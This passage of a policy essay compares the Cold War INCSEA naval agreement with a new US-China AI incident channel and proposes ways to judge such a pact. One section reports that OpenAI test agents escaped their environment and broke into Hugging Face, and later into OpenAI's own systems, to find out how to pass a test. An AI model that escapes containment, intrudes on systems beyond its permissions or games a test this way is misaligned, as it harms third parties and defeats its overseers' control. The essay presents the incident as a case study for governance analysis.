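| Feature | INCSEA | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Full agreement and protocol | One sentence in each summit statement |
| Subject | Warships and military aircraft near each other | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", undefined |
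| Rules of conduct | Yes | None announced |
| Advance warning | Three to five days for planned dangers | None announced |
| Who runs it | The two navies | Not announced |
| Complaints | Through naval attachés | No procedure announced |
| Review | Annual navy meeting | An AI dialogue, with no public timetable after November 2026 |
| Duration | Renews every three years; six months' notice to leave | Not announced |

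Some of the gaps may soon be filled, since the channel is only a few months old and the two governments may have agreed on more than they have published. The INCSEA negotiators needed two rounds of talks, and they started with a clearer problem.

Even if officials fill in every row, at first only the company that caused an AI accident may know about it, whereas crews can see most breaches of INCSEA for themselves. Elmgren and Koh admit that neither country has good domestic arrangements for reporting such accidents, so a government could keep every promise to its rival and still send no warning because nobody had told it about the accident.

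A government that does know may prefer to keep quiet, since a useful warning can reveal what a model can do and which safeguards failed. Suppose that revealing this would do the government 3 units of harm, that retaliation by a rival who blamed it for the incident would do 20, and that a warning prevents retaliation if the rival believes it. If the rival is sure to believe the warning, sending it makes sense whenever the chance of retaliation without it is above 15%. If the rival would believe it only half the time, the chance has to be above 30%. Regular meetings could therefore make warnings more likely even if they never produced another agreement, because officials who have exchanged accurate reports about small incidents have some reason to believe a report about a large one. In this respect the channel is closer to the Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, which also relied on self-reporting,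 than to INCSEA.

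## Should an AI risk pact be judged by whether it stays narrow and lasts?

People who recommend an AI incident channel often argue by analogy with the Cold War. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, did so two years before Washington and Beijing agreed to open one. In Ruhl's version, the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow for the nuclear age, and the hotline helped to fix that. AI is also promising and prone to accidents, so the two governments should not wait for a crisis of their own. (Ruhl lists the invasion of Afghanistan among the crises that leaders tried to calm over the hotline, which is a generous description of Carter's protest.)

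This is an argument for having a channel. The view that an AI pact should stay narrow, and that it succeeds if it lasts, needs more premises:

1. The hotline and INCSEA reduced danger while the two governments remained enemies.
2. They could do this for decades because they were narrow.
3. AI creates the same kind of danger between the United States and China, a disaster that neither wants but that either could set off by accident or by misreading the other.
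4. An AI risk pact exists to reduce that danger, and changing the other country's politics is no part of its purpose.
5. Therefore governments should keep such a pact narrow, and judge it by whether it stays narrow and lasts.

There is decent evidence that the two agreements reduced danger. INCSEA probably caused part of the fall in incidents, and the hotline helped clear up at least two misunderstandings in June 1967.

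Narrowness only partly explains why the hotline and INCSEA lasted. The 1972 space agreement was narrow but lapsed after ten years, while the ABM Treaty demanded more and lasted thirty. China has broken off the narrow MMCA talks several times. INCSEA also benefited from the fact that a navy that left it would have suffered almost at once. Narrowness will not preserve a pact if one side can leave without harming itself.

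Even if all four premises were true, they would only support making a pact narrow, not judging it by how long it lasts. A pact can stay in force long after it has stopped working. INCSEA's survival during the Cold War was some evidence of success because the navies kept using it. If the reviews have stopped, its survival since 2021 is much weaker evidence.

### Ships and AI systems

The premise that AI dangers resemble those at sea is the hardest to defend. A sailor can see a gun turn towards the ship, but at first only a company's staff can notice most AI accidents, and even they may miss them.

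A warship also flies a flag that shows which government it belongs to. An AI agent carries no such mark, and investigators may learn very little from the model behind it. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Anyone can download and run some of the best. If a Chinese model attacked an American hospital, the person running it might be a criminal in a third country whom neither government had heard of.

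The two navies owned their ships and could give orders to the captains. Private companies build and run most advanced AI systems, and they have reasons to keep quiet about an accident, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting trade secrets. Thorbecke wants companies and researchers in the two countries to share safety information directly. Godek and Elmgren would instead bring industry representatives into the working groups of an official dialogue. Either arrangement would help, but a government that relied on it could still pass on only what companies chose to disclose.

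Speed matters too. INCSEA worked mostly through rules that captains knew before their ships met. A captain had no time to consult Moscow when a destroyer turned across his bow, and an official will have even less time to consult anyone while an AI agent is attacking a network. The AI channel has no rules of conduct so far, so it has to rely on messages, which work worst when there is little time.

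The last difference is that American and Soviet naval officers belonged to much the same profession, though AI researchers have something like a shared profession too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that since 2017 Americans have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other country. Experts convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University met unofficially in neutral countries over five years, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, the Cambridge researcher Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh compares such contacts to the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept talking throughout the Cold War.

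But researchers cannot give orders. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this an "expertise-authority gap": companies and universities understand the most advanced systems, while governments make policy and handle crises. An admiral at an INCSEA review, by contrast, understood what had gone wrong and could order a captain to stop. Xiao, who works at the Tsinghua centre that took part in the talks with Brookings, adds that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. Some worry that frank technical discussion could make it harder to travel later.

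The naval talks with China did badly largely because China rejected the American presence in the waters near Hainan. An AI pact could avoid a similar dispute, because neither government claims a right to let its companies' AI agents break into foreign networks by accident. Either could apologise for such a break-in without giving up a legal position. This does not apply to deliberate hacking, which both governments do and neither is likely to discuss honestly.

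### If Hugging Face had been Chinese

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, to find out how to pass the test (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

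Suppose the victim had been a similar company in Hangzhou, and the two governments already had an AI agreement with INCSEA's procedures, including advance notice of planned dangers, complaints through a named official and a yearly review.

Advance notice would almost certainly have failed. A navy can announce a missile test because it knows where the missile will land. OpenAI did not expect its test to affect anyone outside the company, so it would have seen nothing to announce. A notice might also have revealed that the test involved an unreleased model more capable than any OpenAI was selling.

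The worst period would have been the five days between the two announcements. The company in Hangzhou would have found an intruder that, according to Fortune (2026), took tens of thousands of automated actions, and Chinese investigators might have traced some of them to American computers. Beijing would presumably have asked Washington for an explanation. If OpenAI had not yet told the government, American officials would have denied in good faith that the United States was involved, and on 21 July the denial would have turned out to be wrong. Johnson took a similar risk in 1967 when he passed on Israel's assurance that the firing in Syria had stopped.

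A correct explanation might not have convinced Beijing either, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Some invented numbers show how much depends on past honesty. Say Chinese officials start with a 30% belief that the break-in was an accident. They expect Washington to send an explanation 90% of the time after a real accident, and to send the same explanation as a lie 50% of the time after a deliberate attack. The message should then raise their belief in an accident to

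(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 44%.

If years of accurate reports about smaller accidents had persuaded them that Washington would lie only 10% of the time, the same message would raise it to about 79%. The first message through a new channel is therefore much less convincing than the fiftieth, even if the wording is identical.

The complaint would probably have fared better. The victim had its own records of the intrusion, much as a ship's crew has photographs, and Beijing could have given them to whichever American office ran the channel. The victim might have objected, since the records would also show how it defended itself. Washington could not have promised to discipline anyone, as a Soviet admiral once did, because the people who ran the test worked for OpenAI. But it could have asked OpenAI to explain what happened and told Beijing what would change.

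Publicity would have made it harder for officials to discuss the accident quietly if the victim had been Chinese, because newspapers were already using the case in a trade dispute. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in after the safeguards on American models stopped them from helping. Within days, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who used this to argue against Western restrictions on Chinese technology.

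The review could have worked surprisingly well. After the real incident, OpenAI let in two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. But Redwood Research (2026) explains that the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to the agents' behavior in the attack on Hugging Face. They did not investigate the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

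OpenAI would probably not have let Chinese officials spend six days in its offices, so they would have had to rely on a report written by Americans, with a scope the company had negotiated. This is a less serious limitation than it seems, because INCSEA's reviews also relied on each side's account of its own conduct, and neither navy let the other question its crews. The published report came out on 26 August, in good time for a yearly meeting.

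None of these steps would have prevented the break-in, which the victim stopped before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. An INCSEA-style agreement would mainly have helped keep Beijing from retaliating against the wrong culprit.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Supporters of narrow pacts can accept all this and still say that nothing more ambitious would work. They mainly argue that the two governments can agree on what to do about an escaped AI agent without agreeing on how people should live.

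ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that misunderstanding damages trust between East Asia and the West more than people suppose, and real conflicts of value damage it less. Even when their values do conflict, countries can often agree on a practical measure without agreeing on the principle behind it. They also don't need common rules for everything. Different cultures may want different standards for AI in hospitals, for example, but automated weapons that react faster than people can think endanger everyone. The paper draws on a 2019 workshop of British, Chinese and Japanese scholars. Many of them already worked together across borders, so they may be more inclined than two defence ministries to blame distrust on misunderstanding.

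In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law for arrangements like this, in which people settle what to do without settling why. They were writing about AI researchers who disagreed about whether to worry more about present or future harms, so applying the idea to rival states extends it. Their two conditions seem to hold here, since nobody will soon settle the argument between liberal democracy and one-party rule, and AI accidents are already happening.

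Stix and Maas mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement of this method. The declaration covers almost everything a state can do to its citizens, which makes it an awkward example for the view that states without shared values need a narrow subject. But the Soviet Union abstained when the UN adopted it in 1948, and many governments that voted for it have ignored it since. Governments can agree on a very wide text without sharing reasons if they don't have to do much about it.

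Stix and Maas think the worst result is an agreement on vague principles such as "responsible AI", which hides a disagreement without producing any action. They advise sticking to concrete measures, but admit that an agreement limited to such measures is a stopgap and can be brittle, because the parties have never worked out where their agreement ends. Rawls had a similar worry about treaties that rest only on self-interest.

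A narrow promise may also be more likely to last after the leaders who made it leave office. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons survived the change from Biden to Trump, while the broader Geneva talks never had a second round. But the Lima promise was easy to keep because it required neither side to give anything up.

Finally, a narrow pact does not threaten either government's hold on power. An official can report an escaped AI agent without conceding anything about elections, censorship, Taiwan or technological rivalry. When Bessent proposed the incident alerts in September 2026, the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

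The remaining question is what a pact should cover. Bucknall and colleagues examined how cooperating with a rival might backfire in four areas of technical work. Cooperation could speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or create an opening for sabotage.

| Area | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims | Proving how much computing power a company used | Inspectors learn secrets, or a rival builds in a way to cheat |
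| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country steers the standard to its own advantage |
| Shared infrastructure | A joint computing centre | A rival misuses or tampers with the machines |
| Testing of models | Joint tests of hacking ability | Methods that bring out a model's full ability also help the rival |

Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two areas more suitable for cooperation between rivals. Protocols are fairly safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. For the same reason, agreeing on them may change very little, which is Downs and colleagues' objection to easy agreements in general. Bucknall and colleagues also assessed only the risks of cooperating, so a subject they rate as safe could still be useless.

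One of their historical examples shows that a narrow step can be safe and useful. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

### Pacts that grow

Critics of narrow pacts reply that rules on AI are never just technical. Participants in the study *Lost in Translation* (2026) complained that widely used ethical frameworks for AI build in one culture's ideas of harm and fairness, so they fail elsewhere. Governments could even disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". If a chatbot helped people in Shanghai organise a protest, Chinese officials might call that a serious incident and American officials might call it free speech. On this view, a democracy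 that signs a pact with an authoritarian state must either bring that state closer to its own values or risk endorsing that state's values.

Clashes of values are a better reason to keep an AI pact narrow than to widen it. *Global, selective, or both?* (von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge, 2026) notes that American and European policymakers often cite such clashes as a reason not to cooperate with non-democracies on AI rules. The difficulty is greatest for broad rules about what AI may say or whom it may watch. A definition limited to danger to life and property, like the one Elmgren and Koh propose, avoids most of it.

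The speed of AI development is a stronger reason to want a pact that can grow. INCSEA defined aircraft as "manned", which caused little trouble for about fifty years, but a definition in an AI pact may not last a year. Experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected freely available models, especially Chinese ones, to be able to repeat the attack within months. A pact that covered only a few leading companies could be out of date before its first annual review.

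For this reason, several proposals count on limited cooperation growing over time. Xiao would begin with emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and let them develop into a fuller crisis system. Kimmel suggests a working group that starts with easy information sharing and "ratchets up" to real technical and political cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, wanted the leaders to build a common understanding first and leave specific outcomes for later. The Cold War record gives only modest support to these hopes for spillover, since Moscow accepted the largest steps after its leadership had changed.

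Xiao's plan also recommends avoiding new sanctions just before a dialogue, because progress depends on a minimum of confidence between the two sides. That may be true of ambitious talks, but if both governments came to treat the incident channel as dependent on confidence too, it would be least likely to work just after new sanctions, when an accident would look most suspicious.

States can also update a pact for new technology without adding new subjects, as Moscow and Washington did each time they changed the hotline's equipment. An AI pact could put its definitions in an annex that officials revise every six months, leaving the promises in the main text unchanged.

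States could make separate agreements for new dangers. Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge describe nuclear governance as a "stack" in which states can accept a treaty on the spread of weapons without joining the groups that control exports or intercept shipments. If the United States and China built AI agreements this way, a quarrel over one need not end the rest. The drawback is that some dangers can be left out of every agreement, as drones were at sea.

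### Limits on what anyone may build

A different group of critics wants binding limits on AI development, and thinks that a hotline misses the main danger because it restrains nobody.

The fullest version of this view is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Its first article bans members from developing or using superintelligence, or trying to. Members would also have to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the treaty from doing so. This requirement goes further than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because its drafters believe that even one success anywhere, including an accidental one, would be too many.

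On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a milder request, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures. According to Willison (2026), the signers feared the combination of fierce competition and AI that speeds up its own development. The signers did not ask for a slowdown yet or say what should trigger one.

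The request makes sense if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as the Axios headline suggests. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its training and that the world might have to pace AI development. In September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the idea in their dialogue. The governments announced a dialogue and a channel, with no limits on anyone.

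*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper the free-market R Street Institute wrote shortly before the May summit, argues that the two countries should keep to crisis channels and avoid enforceable limits. After Japan withdrew from the Washington naval treaty system in 1934, R Street writes, the other members found that they had planned their fleets around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly built a huge arsenal of them. R Street thinks an AI agreement would fare worse because AI has no measure equivalent to a battleship's tonnage, and a lawful research programme looks the same as an unlawful one.

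The naval example is weaker evidence than R Street suggests, because without the treaty Japan could have started building freely twelve years earlier. The biological example is stronger, because that treaty had no inspections and the cheating went undetected for years. But it is also a reason to work on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. They say methods for checking the use of computing power are still at an early stage, so a government that wanted limits could not rely on them yet.

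People on both sides of this argument sometimes assume that narrow pacts must be undemanding. Older agreements show that the two qualities vary separately.

| | Little change required | Much change required |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject | Lima statement of 2024 | ABM Treaty, probably |
| Wide subject | Basic Principles of 1972 | European Community |

The ABM Treaty could stay narrow partly because satellites could spot a forbidden radar. The superintelligence treaty would begin with a single ban, but to enforce it, members would have to supervise advanced chips, the factories that make them and some kinds of research, and deal with countries that had refused to sign. This is functional spillover of the kind Haas described. An AI pact can probably be both narrow and demanding only if a breach is visible from outside.

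One such rule could cover tests like OpenAI's, in which the company deliberately turned off safeguards to measure how well its models could attack computers. Governments could require companies to run these tests only on machines with no connection to any outside network. The rule would slow companies down and cost them money, and like the ban on mock attacks, it would forbid one dangerous practice without restricting the wider rivalry. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter a laboratory, because an agent found in someone else's network would be evidence of a breach. But a company could break the rule for years without anyone noticing, as long as no agent escaped.

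### What to look for after five years

If the pact is meant to reduce danger, governments need more direct signs of whether it does so than how long it has lasted. The following signs would be reasonable for the AI incident channel in September 2031.

| Sign | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Use in a bad year | A scheduled review took place after one government had cut other contacts |
| Embarrassing reports | Each government reported an accident of its own before the press did |
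| Speed | Reports arrived within hours of a company informing its government |
| Accuracy | Later investigations confirmed nearly all of the reports |
| Changed practice | Each side stopped doing something because the other had complained |
| Upkeep | Officials updated the definitions without reopening the whole pact |

Embarrassing reports are probably the most telling sign that a pact is working. A government will readily report a harmless fault or a competitor's mistake, but it gains little from admitting its own accident unless it wants to be believed later. Lehman claimed that Soviet harassment stopped after American complaints, and a change in practice under an AI pact would be the nearest equivalent. It would also be the best evidence against the suspicion that the pact is shallow.

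Outsiders could check part of this by comparing the accidents reported through the channel with those that journalists and researchers learn about. If they learned of 12 serious cross-border accidents in five years, and 9 had been reported through the channel before becoming public, the channel would be working. If only 2 had been, companies or governments would be hiding the rest. The two governments could publish the number and timing of reports but keep the contents secret, preserving the confidentiality that made admissions easier at the INCSEA reviews.

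A channel that goes unused is harder to judge, because there may have been no accidents or nobody may have reported them. Regular drills would help. Twice a year, officials could simulate an accident at a real company and time how long the warning took to reach someone in the other capital with the power to act on it. A drill might show, for instance, that most of the delay was at the company, where lawyers held the warning for three days before it was sent across the Pacific in four minutes.

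An AI risk pact should get credit only for outcomes that would not have happened without it. In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Graham Webster of Stanford University summarises "AI Safety in Parallel", an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would take its own precautions, with some contact between experts, because the two may never trust each other enough for a real deal. If both countries tightened their testing rules for domestic reasons, accidents could become rarer without any help from the channel between them.

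Popular measures such as friendly summit statements and a longer agenda should count for very little, because they are easy to produce when relations are good and don't make a warning arrive sooner. No one should mark the pact down because China is still a one-party state in 2031, since warnings can be accurate without political change. If the two governments do agree to limit what companies may build, they would be wise to put the limits in a separate treaty, so that a dispute over them doesn't also shut down the warning channel.
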